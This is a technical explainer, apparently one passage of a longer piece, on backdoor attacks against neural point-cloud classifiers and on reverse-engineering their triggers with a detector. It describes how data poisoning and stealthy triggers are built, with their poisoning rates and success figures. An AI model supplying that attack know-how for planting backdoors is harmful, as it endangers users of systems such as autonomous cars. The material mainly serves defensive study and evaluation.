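# Detecting and reverse-engineering backdoor triggers in point-cloud networks

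## What is a point-cloud backdoor, and what can a defender examine?

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates sampled from the surfaces of objects. Laser scanners (LiDAR), radar and ultrasonic sensors produce them, and researchers also sample them from computer-aided design (CAD) models. Some clouds include extra values for each point, such as the direction of the surface (its normal) or the intensity of the reflected laser pulse. Autonomous driving, industrial robotics and augmented reality use neural networks to classify point clouds.

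A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a point-cloud network give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a certain change, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, gave the example of a pedestrian carrying a ball. The ball adds a few points to the scan, and a backdoored classifier in an autonomous car labels the pedestrian as a car. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *PointBA*, showed that a slight rotation of the object can also serve as a trigger. A defender could find and delete the extra points left by the ball, but a rotation leaves no extra points to find.

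### How PointNet turns points into a label

A file lists the points of a cloud in some order, but the order carries no information, and a classifier should return the same label for all n! possible orders. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, met this requirement with a design on which many later 3D classifiers build. A small network h, with the same weights for every point, converts each point's three coordinates into K feature values, or channels (K is 1,024 in the standard version). Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each channel across all the points. A second network γ converts the K surviving numbers into class scores, so the classifier has the form

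f({x₁, …, xₙ}) = γ(maxᵢ h(xᵢ)).

The maximum of a set does not depend on the order of its members, so the label does not either.

Four points and three channels are enough to see what follows from this. Suppose that h gives these values:

| Point | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| p₂ | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| p₃ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| p₄ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
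| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Point p₁ supplies the maximum in channel 1, p₂ in channel 2 and p₃ in channel 3. Point p₄ supplies none, so deleting it would not change the bottom row. Suppose γ scores "chair" as the sum of channels 1 and 2, and "toilet" as twice channel 3. Chair scores 1.7 and toilet 1.4, so the label is "chair". Adding a fifth point with the features (0.1, 0.2, 1.5) changes the bottom row to (0.9, 0.8, 1.5). This raises the toilet score to 3.0 and flips the label, even though the original four points are all still there. A fifth point with the features (0.8, 0.5, 0.6) would have changed nothing, because none of its features exceeds the maximum in its channel.

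In this example p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the critical points of the shape, meaning the points whose features survive max pooling and therefore determine the network's global description of it. Qi and colleagues proved that the output stays the same for any cloud that contains all the critical points and whose other points all lie in the upper-bound shape, the larger set of every position whose features exceed none of the maxima. They also proved that a shape has at most K critical points. That bound is loose in practice because K is 1,024, the same as the usual number of input points. In their visualisations, the critical points trace out something like the skeleton of the object. Deleting half of the input points reduced the network's accuracy by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose the points to delete.

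This robustness does not protect against a point that lies outside the upper-bound shape. A network can fit poisoned data simply by giving very high values, in a few channels, to any point near the trigger's position, and tying those channels to the attacker's class. The trigger points then become critical points in every shape that carries them. A rotation trigger instead changes all the rows of the table at once, and perhaps the set of critical points, but it adds no row that a defender could single out.

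Unlike the example, the complete PointNet includes alignment networks that estimate a transformation from the whole cloud and apply it to every point, so an added point can also shift the features of the others. *iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) describes two later architectures. PointNet++ groups neighbouring points at several scales to capture local detail, and DGCNN builds graphs on the points and extracts features from those graphs. In both, a point's features depend on its surroundings, which gives a trigger more ways to act. *iBA* reports that high-frequency jitter of the points can deceive PointNet++ but leave PointNet and DGCNN unaffected, while a trigger produced by a diffusion model works on PointNet++ and DGCNN but fails on PointNet. Defenders therefore need to test a defence separately on each architecture.

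### Poisoning, and how to measure its success

Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In Xiang and colleagues' scenario, an organisation trains a classifier on shapes from many contributors, one of whom is the attacker. The attacker takes clean shapes from a source class s, applies the trigger m to each, relabels the results as the target class t and contributes the set B = {(m(X), t)}. The organisation then minimises its usual training loss over the clean data and B. The attack requires no change to the organisation's code and no knowledge of the network.

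An attack can work with a small number of poisoned training shapes, B. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) considers attacks that used 15 poisoned shapes against a training set of 9,843. Most later experiments use far more, typically 5 or 10 per cent of the training set, though *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 96.27 per cent with 2.5 per cent poisoned.

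The attacker's abilities also differ between papers. Xiang and colleagues poison a single source class, so the trigger should work only on that class, such as pedestrians. Li and colleagues want the trigger to work on any shape. They also tested a clean-label attack, which modifies only shapes that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct. It succeeded about half the time, compared with more than 95 per cent for the version with false labels. Feng and colleagues give the attacker control of the entire training process, as could happen when someone downloads a finished model from a stranger.

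The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it labels correctly, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, measured 89.1 per cent clean accuracy for an unpoisoned PointNet and 86.4 per cent for one with a ball-shaped trigger, whose success rate was 99.8 per cent. In a similar comparison, Feng and colleagues found the backdoored PointNet slightly more accurate than the clean one, at 89.67 against 89.14 per cent. Differences of this size look like ordinary variation between training runs, so a defender who checks only clean accuracy will learn almost nothing about backdoors.

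### The families of triggers

An insertion trigger consists of extra points added to the cloud. The attack of Xiang and colleagues, which later papers call PCBA, replaces a cloud X with X ∪ V, where V = {uᵢ + c}. The vector c sets the position of the added cluster, and the uᵢ set its local geometry. The attacker chooses c using a surrogate classifier trained on the attacker's own data, and chooses the uᵢ so that the cluster is about as dense as the shape around it and survives filters that remove outliers. Position affected the attack's success much more than geometry did, which is consistent with the toy example, where a single point in the right place can produce the change.

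PointBA-I, the ball trigger of Li and colleagues, replaces up to 5 per cent of the points with a small sphere, so the total stays constant. Feng and colleagues centre the sphere at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and give it 3 per cent of the points, while Gao and colleagues centre it at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), close to the origin, and give it 1 per cent. Results for "the ball trigger" in different papers therefore do not always describe the same trigger.

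All but one of the remaining families are geometric triggers, which move, rotate, deform or resample the existing points. The exception leaves the coordinates unchanged and changes other values.

PointBA-O, a rotation trigger from Li and colleagues, multiplies the coordinates by a rotation matrix, X → XA. Experiments usually rotate the shape by 10° about the vertical axis, but 5° is enough. NRBdoor uses a more general matrix. The version in the supplement to *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* (2026) has the rows (1, 0.1, 0.2), (0, 0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), which shear the shape and squeeze it slightly.

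IRBA, the attack of Gao and colleagues, bends the shape locally. It picks a number of anchor points aⱼ spread over the surface (16 is a common choice). For each anchor it rotates and scales the whole cloud around that anchor, T(x, aⱼ) = RS(x − aⱼ) + aⱼ, and then moves every point to a weighted average of the results:

x̂ = Σⱼ K(x, aⱼ) T(x, aⱼ) / Σⱼ K(x, aⱼ), with K(x, a) = exp(−‖x − a‖² / 2h²).

A point close to one anchor mostly follows that anchor's transformation, and a point between two anchors follows a blend of both. The anchors depend on the shape, so the same settings move the points of a chair differently from those of a lamp.

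Bian and colleagues' attack, iBA, distorts the cloud with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape and rebuilds it. This one rebuilds the shape by folding a flat grid into 3D. The result has characteristic errors, including grid-like textures and small distortions, which serve as the trigger. A smoothing step lets the attacker adjust the distortion from none to that of the full reconstruction.

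Spectral triggers need a little more mathematics. Feng and colleagues connect each point of a patch S to its ten nearest neighbours and form the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where A records the connections and D the number of connections at each point. The eigenvectors of L, as the columns of a matrix U, play the role that sine waves play for sound. The product UᵀS splits the coordinates into coarse components (the overall form of the patch) and fine ones (surface detail). The attacker adds a learned pattern ξ to these components and transforms back:

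Sᵖ = U(UᵀS + ξ).

Since U is orthonormal, this equals S + Uξ. The pattern ξ is the same for every shape, but U depends on how the points in each patch are arranged, so the visible displacement Uξ differs from patch to patch. IBAPC, the older spectral attack, applies the idea to the whole cloud. SPBA, from Feng and colleagues, applies it to 16 patches of 32 points each, chosen where the surface is most irregular and a viewer is least likely to notice the change. The patches overlap and together cover about 44 per cent of the points.

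UAtt3D, the attack in *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, barely changes the object's surface. It resamples the cloud so that the points are spread over the surface more evenly than in a normal scan or a random draw, and this evenness is the trigger. Visual inspection will not catch it, because people take the evenness for higher quality. When survey participants had to pick the best-looking of four clouds, they chose the attacked version in 1,419 of the 1,760 questions that contained one, and an unaltered cloud in only 170 of 880.

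SRBA, from *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds* (2024), shifts additional features of points, such as their reflected intensity, without moving the points (Yang, Liu and colleagues, *Information Blackhole*, 2026). Only networks that take such features as input are vulnerable, and a defence that examines only coordinates cannot detect the trigger.

A reverse-engineering defence searches a trained model for an input change that acts like a trigger. Its target is whatever the attacker keeps constant from one shape to the next, which matters more to the search than the visible change. The size of that constant part varies enormously.

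| Trigger | Effect on the cloud | Constant across shapes |
|---|---|---|
| PCBA, PointBA-I | A small extra cluster | A position (three numbers) |
| PointBA-O | A turn of the whole shape | One angle |
| NRBdoor | A shear and squeeze of the whole shape | Nine matrix entries |
| IRBA | Smooth local bending | An angle, a scale, the number of anchors, a bandwidth |
| iBA | Reconstruction errors | The weights of an autoencoder |
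| IBAPC | Displacement across the whole cloud | A spectral pattern of 3,072 numbers |
| SPBA | Displacement in selected patches | A spectral pattern of 96 numbers |
| UAtt3D | More even spacing | A resampling procedure |
| SRBA | Altered feature values, same coordinates | A shift in the features |

Nearly all of this work links one trigger to one target class, but *STONE* (2025) presents a trigger design for several target classes.

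### What the defender holds

A defender who holds the training set can look for poisoned samples by checking labels, or by training a model on the data, discarding samples that produce unusual activations and training again. They can also alter the training to keep the backdoor from forming. Gao and colleagues poisoned a dataset with shapes rotated by 10° and then trained with random rotations of all samples, a common practice in 3D learning. The attack succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time with random angles up to 10°, 11.7 per cent with angles up to 20°, and 3.4 per cent with angles from the full circle. They suggest that the random rotations produce samples much like the poisoned ones, so the network does not learn a consistent link between the rotation and the target class. The last of these models had almost no working backdoor despite its poisoned training data, so a defender cannot judge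 whether a model is backdoored from its training data alone.

Many users of a classifier never see its training data. In the detection paper by Xiang and colleagues, the defender is such a user, for instance someone with a mobile app, who has the trained classifier and a small set of clean shapes collected independently. The defender wants to find out whether the model contains a backdoor and, if so, which class is the target, but cannot train a clean classifier for comparison. They therefore have to compare the suspect model's classes with one another and look for one that behaves abnormally, for example because inserting a point very close to its shapes changes their labels. Recovering the trigger positions depends on this comparison.

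Some models that nobody has attacked contain intrinsic backdoors. For certain source classes, adding a single point at one location near most of the shapes makes the model assign most of them to the same wrong class. These weaknesses can easily cause false alarms, and Xiang and colleagues call distinguishing them from planted backdoors an open problem. Each search also assumes a particular way of embedding the trigger. A search over positions for an added point can find an inserted ball of points, but there is no reason to expect it to find a trigger that bends the shape.

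At run time, a defender sees one input at a time, along with the model's prediction, and must decide whether that input carries a trigger. They can corrupt the input and watch when the predicted label changes, or look for the points that contribute most to the prediction. They may not need the training data or access to the model's internals. An alarm applies only to one input, and a long period without alarms is weak evidence that the model is clean, because a backdoor produces nothing unusual until someone presents the trigger.

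What a defender can examine also depends on the attacker's role. If the attacker only contributed data, the trainer still has a dataset to clean. If the attacker trained the model, as Feng and colleagues assume, the buyer normally has no trustworthy training set. They nonetheless tested their attack against FLARE, a method that searches training data for poisoned samples. That result applies to a defender who received the poisoned data along with the model, which seems unusual.

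### Datasets and measures

Most experiments use ModelNet40, which has 12,311 CAD models of man-made objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ShapeNetPart has 16 categories, and the backdoor papers use 12,128 of its shapes for training and 2,874 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from each surface and rescale the cloud to a standard size. ShapeNetPart is the easier dataset. Feng and colleagues' clean classifiers averaged 98.83 per cent accuracy on it and 89.73 per cent on ModelNet40.

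Both collections make attacks and defences look more effective than they would on real scans. The ModelNet40 shapes share a common orientation, so a 10° turn is easy to distinguish, and a fixed position such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) falls in a similar place relative to every chair. Real scans have uneven density, sensor noise and missing sides, and Feng and colleagues list the absence of these among the limits of their evaluation.

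A run-time detector normally gives each input a score and raises an alarm above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The F1 score applies to one fixed threshold. With TP for triggered inputs caught, FP for false alarms and FN for triggered inputs missed,

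F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Unlike the AUC, F1 depends on how common triggers are. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of triggered inputs and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of clean ones. If 100 of 1,000 inputs carry a trigger, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 45, for an F1 of 0.77. If only 10 carry a trigger, it catches 9 and wrongly flags about 50. F1 drops to 0.26, and five alarms in six are false, although the detector has not changed. Feng and colleagues report an F1 of 95.94 per cent and an AUC of 97.52 per cent for PointCRT, a corruption-based detector, against the ball trigger. Only the AUC would still apply where triggers are rare. But even the AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use in a car, where a false-alarm rate of a few per cent could be intolerable. For FLARE, they give only a true-positive rate, which does not show how often it raises false alarms.

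Detectors that judge whole models are hard to test on large samples because each verdict requires a separately trained network. The detection paper by Xiang and colleagues uses nine attacked classifiers and nine clean ones, so a single false alarm changes the measured false-alarm rate by 11 percentage points.

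## How can the position of inserted trigger points be recovered from a trained model?

Researchers first searched trained models for triggers in image classifiers, and the best-known method comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*. They take each label in turn, treat it as a possible target, and look for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images of all the other classes. A patch consists of a pattern Δ of colours and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image x, it gives

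x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The pattern replaces the original colour where the mask m is 1 and leaves the image unchanged where m is 0. The search minimises the classification error for the supposed target plus λ times the sum of the mask values, a term that penalises large patches. It adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99 per cent of the images.

A backdoored label should stand out because a patch no larger than the attacker's trigger is enough to make the model predict it, while other labels need much larger patches. Wang and colleagues measure how far each label's patch size is from the median, divide that distance by a robust estimate of the spread, and flag any label whose patch is more than 2 of these units below the median. All six of their backdoored models had a label that deviated by more than 3 units, and none of the clean versions had one that deviated by more than 2.

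The recovered patches did not always match the planted ones. In one face-recognition model, the values in the planted mask summed to 576 and those in the recovered mask to 171. In two other models, the recovered patch appeared in a different part of the image and was between an eleventh and a sixth of the original size. This happens because the search finds the smallest change that activates the backdoor, which may differ from the attacker's. A search over positions in space may likewise recover positions that differ from those the attacker used.

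*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) describes a related method for faint perturbations spread over an image. The method runs a separate search for each ordered pair of source and target classes, or K(K − 1) searches for K classes, and looks for a pair that needs an abnormally small perturbation.

Neither method works for inserted points, because a point cloud has no pixels to mask or perturb. The size of the change is also uninformative, since adding one point is the same size of change wherever it goes. A detector can instead look for an abnormality in how close to the object an added point can be while still changing the label of most shapes in a class. The search also lacks the limits that a fixed colour range provides, because a point can go anywhere in space. The 3D detector that Xiang and colleagues presented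 at ICASSP 2022 therefore searches for a position and judges it by its distance from the object.

### Why one probe point is enough

If only the position c of a PCBA trigger matters, a defender can search over three coordinates instead of the 96 needed to specify the exact local shape of a 32-point trigger.

The attack experiments by Xiang and colleagues support the simpler search. They tried four shapes at the same position for each class pair: points spaced evenly on a small sphere, points scattered at random on a sphere, points scattered throughout a ball, and points on half a sphere, which imitates the part of a real ball that a scanner captures. On ModelNet40, the average success rate was between 93.2 and 96.9 per cent for every combination of shape and architecture. The arrangement of the scattered points varied between clouds, so the networks cannot have relied on an exact arrangement.

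Changing the position had a larger effect. For the attack that makes the classifier label chairs as toilets, 50 more backdoored classifiers were trained with the cluster at random positions, all at the same average distance from the chairs as the optimised position. The best reached a success rate of 91 per cent, against 94 per cent for the optimised position, and some had low success rates.

The trigger also needs very few points. In three attacks where the researchers varied the number, five inserted points gave success rates above 80 per cent, even though random sampling removed about half of each cloud before classification, which would typically have left two or three trigger points. The researchers also plotted the critical points of 36 triggered clouds in backdoored PointNets, and at least some of the inserted points were critical in every cloud.

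The detector therefore inserts a single probe point. This choice is best justified for PointNet. In PointNet++ and DGCNN, which take a point's surroundings into account, a lone probe may produce different features from a cluster of 32 points. The detector worked on both, but only one attack was tested on each.

### The search

The defender has a small set D_s of clean clouds from each class s. Let d(c, X) be the distance from a position c to the nearest point of a cloud X. For a source class s and a target class t, the ideal search would find the position c that

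minimises Σ d(c, X) over the clouds X in D_s,

subject to: f(X ∪ {c}) = t for at least a share π of those clouds.

Xiang and colleagues set π to 0.9, so with ten clouds per class the probe must change the label of nine.

The attacker solves almost the same problem when choosing where to put the trigger. In the attack paper, Xiang and colleagues minimise the same distance on a surrogate classifier, but require only that the point raise the average probability of the target class by 0.02, because poisoning the training data then teaches the victim model to respond to the point. They note that much larger increases may be possible only at positions far from the object. The detector depends on this property of clean classifiers. If adding a point close to the chairs makes a model classify nine out of ten of them as toilets, the model has probably been trained to respond to that position.

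Two difficulties prevent a direct solution. The constraint counts labels, and this count does not change smoothly as the point moves, so it has no useful gradient. Point-cloud classifiers are also fairly robust, so for many class pairs there may be no position near the source shapes that satisfies the constraint.

Xiang and colleagues solve both by no longer specifying the target in advance. For each source class s, they look for the closest position that makes the clouds lose their correct label, whatever label they get instead. The loss to minimise is

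l(c) = Σ [h(s | X ∪ {c}) − max_{k≠s} h(k | X ∪ {c})] + λ Σ d(c, X),

where both sums run over D_s and h(k | ·) is the model's raw score for class k, before the softmax function converts scores into probabilities. Raw scores are easier to optimise because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

The term in brackets is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. In the four-point example from the previous section, "chair" scored 1.7 and "toilet" 1.4, so the margin was 0.3. Adding the fifth point raised "toilet" to 3.0, which reduced the margin to −1.3 and changed the label. Minimising the margin moves the probe towards positions that change labels, while the distance term pulls it back towards the shapes.

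Once the search has found a position ĉ(s), the new labels count as votes. The estimated target class is the one that receives the most:

t̂(s) = the class k ≠ s for which f(X ∪ {ĉ(s)}) = k holds for the largest number of clouds X in D_s.

The loss does not force the ten clouds to agree. A planted backdoor should produce a nearly unanimous vote, but in a clean model the winner may receive only three or four votes. The detector's final score does not include the winner's vote count, even though it looks like useful evidence.

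The algorithm for one source class runs as follows.

1. Draw a random starting position c from a standard normal distribution, and set λ to a small value such as 0.00001.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to c, and move c a short way in the opposite direction (the step size is 0.1).
3. Insert c into each clean cloud and compute ρ, the share of clouds that lose the label s.
4. If ρ is at least 0.9, multiply λ by 1.5. If c is also closer to the clouds than any earlier position that passed this test, store it as ĉ(s).
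5. If ρ is below 0.9, divide λ by 1.5.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 3,000 iterations.

The defender runs this from ten random starts and keeps the best result.

Because the weight λ changes during the search, the defender doesn't have to choose how much distance should matter. While the probe flips too few labels, λ shrinks and the search focuses on flipping more. Once the probe succeeds, λ grows and pulls it towards the shapes until it fails again. Raising λ from 0.00001 to above 1 takes 29 successful iterations in a row, a small fraction of the 3,000 available. The probe therefore moves back and forth across the boundary between success and failure, and the algorithm keeps the successful probe that is closest to the shapes.

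The random starts matter because the loss has flat regions. When the probe is well inside the upper-bound shape of a cloud, moving it slightly does not change PointNet's scores, so only the distance term guides the search. Drawing the starting coordinates from a standard normal distribution puts about four in five starts more than one unit from the origin, which is outside a cloud scaled to fit in a sphere of radius 1.

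If no position ever flips nine labels, ĉ(s) keeps its initial value of infinity and the later statistics are meaningless. Allowing any wrong label, rather than only a fixed target, makes this much less likely.

With ModelNet40's 40 classes, searching by source class takes 40 searches instead of 1,560. The detector also searches each clean cloud separately, for reasons explained below. With ten clouds per class, this adds 400 searches, but each handles one cloud instead of ten, so together they take about as much computation as the 40 class searches. Reducing the number of searches matters more as the number of classes grows. Neural Cleanse, which also needs only one search per class, took 5.2 hours on one graphics card for a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels.

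### Intrinsic backdoors

A close position that flips most labels does not prove that an attack took place, because it may be an intrinsic backdoor.

The same problem occurs in image models. On the 1,283-label face model, Neural Cleanse correctly flagged the backdoored label but also flagged 23 unattacked labels. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows Neural Cleanse finding a patch with nearly perfect success for an unpoisoned class. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) describes an image classifier in which the search found a trigger of size 3.02 for one source class and one of size 7.95 for another, both leading to the same target class. Both triggers were small enough to look suspicious, but a single trigger that worked on both source classes needed a size of 27.18, which indicated that the two were different weaknesses and that one of them was intrinsic.

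In point clouds, Xiang and colleagues attribute intrinsic backdoors to similarity between classes. A night stand and a table, for example, have many surfaces in similar places, so a point where tables often have one may be enough to turn a night stand into a table. (This is an illustration. They do not trace individual weaknesses to particular parts of objects.)

Intrinsic backdoors also depend on the individual network. In the attack paper, Xiang and colleagues added 32 points to each test cloud, at positions optimised to fool one PointNet, then tested the altered clouds on PointNet++ and DGCNN networks that they had trained separately on clean data. The success rate ranged from 0 to 45 per cent, depending on the class pair and the network. A defender therefore cannot compile a single list of intrinsic backdoors for ModelNet40 and exclude them from the findings for every new model.

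As a simple precaution, the 3D detector searches only with clouds that the model classifies correctly. The earlier image detector instead corrected for classes that the model already confused, by estimating the perturbation size that would explain this confusion and adding it to the measured size. Neither step removes intrinsic backdoors, since the model can classify a cloud correctly even when the cloud is very close to the decision boundary.

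The detector therefore combines three statistics for each source class s.

The source distance r_s(s) is the average distance from ĉ(s) to the nearest point of each source-class cloud. It should be small for a planted backdoor, because the attacker must place the trigger close enough for a sensor to capture it with the object. It is also small for an intrinsic backdoor.

The target distance r_t(s) is the average distance from the same position to clouds of the estimated target class. An intrinsic backdoor point should lie close to those clouds, because it works by making the shape look more like the target class. A planted backdoor works because of the poisoned labels, so its point doesn't have to be close to them.

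The similarity score w(s) compares the group position ĉ(s) with positions found separately for each source-class cloud. To find the position ĉ_sw(s, X) for a cloud X, the defender runs the same algorithm on X alone with the estimated target t̂(s). In a backdoored class, most of these searches should find the one position the model has learned. Several positions may work in a class with an intrinsic backdoor, and the closest one can differ between clouds. Xiang and colleagues show an example from the experiment on cones and lamps, where the per-cloud positions all lie near the objects but in different places.

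To measure the agreement, they take the cosine of the angle between the two positions, as seen from the origin, and average it over the clouds:

z(s) = average of ĉ(s) · ĉ_sw(s, X) / (‖ĉ(s)‖ ‖ĉ_sw(s, X)‖).

They then rescale z linearly across the classes, so that the lowest value becomes w = 0 and the highest w = 1. The final score is

r(s) = w(s) · r_t(s) / r_s(s).

Some invented values show why this works better than distance alone.

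| Source class has | r_s | r_t | w | 1/r_s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted backdoor | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 |
| An intrinsic backdoor | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.45 |

Judged by 1/r_s, the planted and intrinsic backdoors look the same. The combined score leaves only the planted one high.

The definition of w has some odd effects. The class with the lowest agreement always scores r = 0, however close its trigger position is, so a backdoor planted in that class would be missed. The cosine also ignores distance from the origin, so two positions in the same direction count as identical even if one is twice as far out. Near the origin, two positions can be close together and still point in quite different directions. This could matter for the ball trigger that some researchers place at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), which is 0.087 from the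 origin. An error of 0.05 at right angles to that position would change its direction by 30°.

### From score to verdict

The detector has one score for each class and must determine whether the largest is too large to be due to chance. Neural Cleanse uses a cut-off of 2 units regardless of the number of labels. If the patch sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of clean labels would be that far below the median by chance. That would be 29 of the 1,283 labels in the face model, close to the 23 that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged. A model with 40 classes would produce about one false label on average.

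The 3D detector fits a null distribution, which describes the scores expected without a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues use a Gamma distribution, which covers positive values and has a long right tail. To account for the number of classes, the detector then calculates how likely it is that the largest of many scores drawn from this distribution would reach the observed maximum.

A backdoored class would distort the null distribution if the defender included it in the fit. Leaving out only the largest score may not be enough, because a trigger planted for one source class often works on others too, an effect Xiang and colleagues call collateral damage. *L-RED* (2020), which describes a related detector for images, suggests that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source class. The 3D detector therefore leaves out every class with the same estimated target as the top-scoring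 class. In the model with a backdoor from night stands to tables, two scores stood out clearly from the rest, and both belonged to classes whose estimated target was "table".

If J is the number of excluded scores and G is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted Gamma distribution, the p-value is

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K − J).

The term G(r_max) is the chance that one clean score is below the observed maximum, and raising it to the power K − J gives the chance that K − J independent clean scores are all below it. The detector reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05, and identifies the estimated target of the top-scoring class as the attacker's target.

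Suppose there are 40 classes and the detector excludes two scores. If the largest score is at the 99th percentile of the null distribution, p = 1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32, because a score that is rare for one class is quite likely to appear among 38. If the largest score is instead at the 99.99th percentile, p = 1 − 0.9999³⁸ ≈ 0.004, and the detector raises an alarm. The threshold of 0.05 corresponds to roughly the 99.87th percentile.

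Thirty-eight scores are too few to locate the 99.87th percentile directly, so the detector estimates it by extending a fitted Gamma distribution far beyond the data. Its decision therefore depends on how well that distribution describes the tail. An extremely small p-value shows that the top score is far from the others, but reading it as a literal probability would be a mistake.

The p-values are probably also somewhat too low for clean models, because the detector removes the largest score before fitting the curve, which makes the tail look thinner than it is. Xiang and colleagues corrected for this in their image detector by accounting for the remaining scores all being below a cut-off, but they don't mention such a correction in their description of the 3D detector. The method in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the classes more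 evenly. It removes the scores of each possible target in turn, computes a p-value each time, and then tests whether the smallest of the K p-values is smaller than chance would explain.

### Results on 18 classifiers

Xiang and colleagues tested the detector on nine backdoored classifiers and nine clean ones trained with the same settings. Seven of the backdoored networks were PointNets, each with a different pair of classes. The other two were a PointNet++ and a DGCNN, both with the attack on chairs. The trigger was always a cluster of random points on a small sphere. This trigger makes the test demanding in one respect, because a filter that deletes points with unusual spacing does little against it. The seven attacks on PointNet still succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time with such a filter in place.

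The defender had ten correctly classified clean clouds per class, none of which the researchers had used for training. The p-values were as follows.

| Source → target | Network | p, backdoored model | p, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair → toilet | PointNet | 0.0033 | 0.38 |
| Vase → curtain | PointNet | below 10⁻³²³ | 0.19 |
| Laptop → chair | PointNet | below 10⁻³²³ | 0.20 |
| Night stand → table | PointNet | below 10⁻³²³ | 0.22 |
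| Sofa → monitor | PointNet | 0.054 | 0.27 |
| Cone → lamp | PointNet | 0.00076 | 0.33 |
| Aeroplane → wardrobe | PointNet | below 10⁻³²³ | 0.093 |
| Chair → toilet | PointNet++ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.99 |
| Chair → toilet | DGCNN | 0.0019 | 0.18 |

At a p-value threshold of 0.05, the detector found eight of the nine attacks, identified the correct target class for all eight, and raised no false alarms. It missed the attack from sofas to monitors, which had a p-value of 0.054, although that backdoor had a success rate of 95 per cent.

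Any threshold between 0.054 and 0.093 would have separated the two groups perfectly, but nobody could have known this range in advance. The sample is also too small to estimate the error rates precisely. The test raised no false alarms on nine clean models and made eight detections out of nine, but at 95 per cent confidence the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28 per cent and the detection rate as low as 57 per cent.

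The results from the clean models are consistent with the suspicion that the p-values are too low. If the null distribution were accurate, p-values from clean models would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and three or four of the nine would be below 0.4, but eight were. This would happen by chance less than one time in 200, so a threshold of 0.05 may well produce false alarms in more than 5 per cent of clean models.

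These results measure whether the method detects the backdoor and identifies its target class. They do not measure how far the estimated trigger position is from the true one, although Xiang and colleagues expect the two to be close. A defender would also need that measurement to use the estimate for filtering suspicious points out of new scans.

Xiang and colleagues also repeated the test with simpler scores. The AUC column in the next table is derived from their p-values and does not appear in their paper. AUC here compares whole models instead of single inputs.

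| Score | Attacks detected | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r_s | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0.78 |
| r_t/r_s | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 0.83 |
| w/r_s | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0.88 |
| w·r_t/r_s | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 |

Using source distance alone would have misclassified four of the nine clean models as backdoored. The clean PointNet++ had an intrinsic backdoor that gave it a p-value of 0.0000082 on this score, lower than those of six of the nine backdoored models. Multiplying this score by either the target distance or the similarity score raised the clean model's p-value above 0.9.

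Intrinsic backdoors can also hide a planted one, because high scores in several unattacked classes widen the fitted null distribution. For the attack on cones, the p-value was 0.24 using source distance alone, 0.014 with the similarity score added, and 0.00076 with the target distance added as well.

Adding just one of the extra factors does not always improve detection. For the clean PointNet trained alongside the first attack, adding only the target distance lowered the p-value from 0.36 to 0.0000092, causing a false alarm that disappeared once the similarity score was included. For DGCNN, source distance alone detected the attack. Adding either of the other factors by itself caused the attack to be missed, but with both added it was detected again. In the missed attack on sofas, the similarity score gave a p-value of 0.014, low enough for an alarm, but the target distance raised it to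 0.054. This would make sense if the trigger were close to where monitors usually have points.

Each factor changes all 40 scores, and therefore the null distribution, so some of this instability is expected. But the combined score was developed and tested on the same small set of attacks, so its clear advantage over the simpler scores may be partly due to that overlap.

### Few classes, many sources and a different attacker

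All of these results come from tests on ModelNet40 with seven class pairs, one trigger shape and one attack design, which the same researchers had invented. The formulas suggest that the detector would have trouble in several cases.

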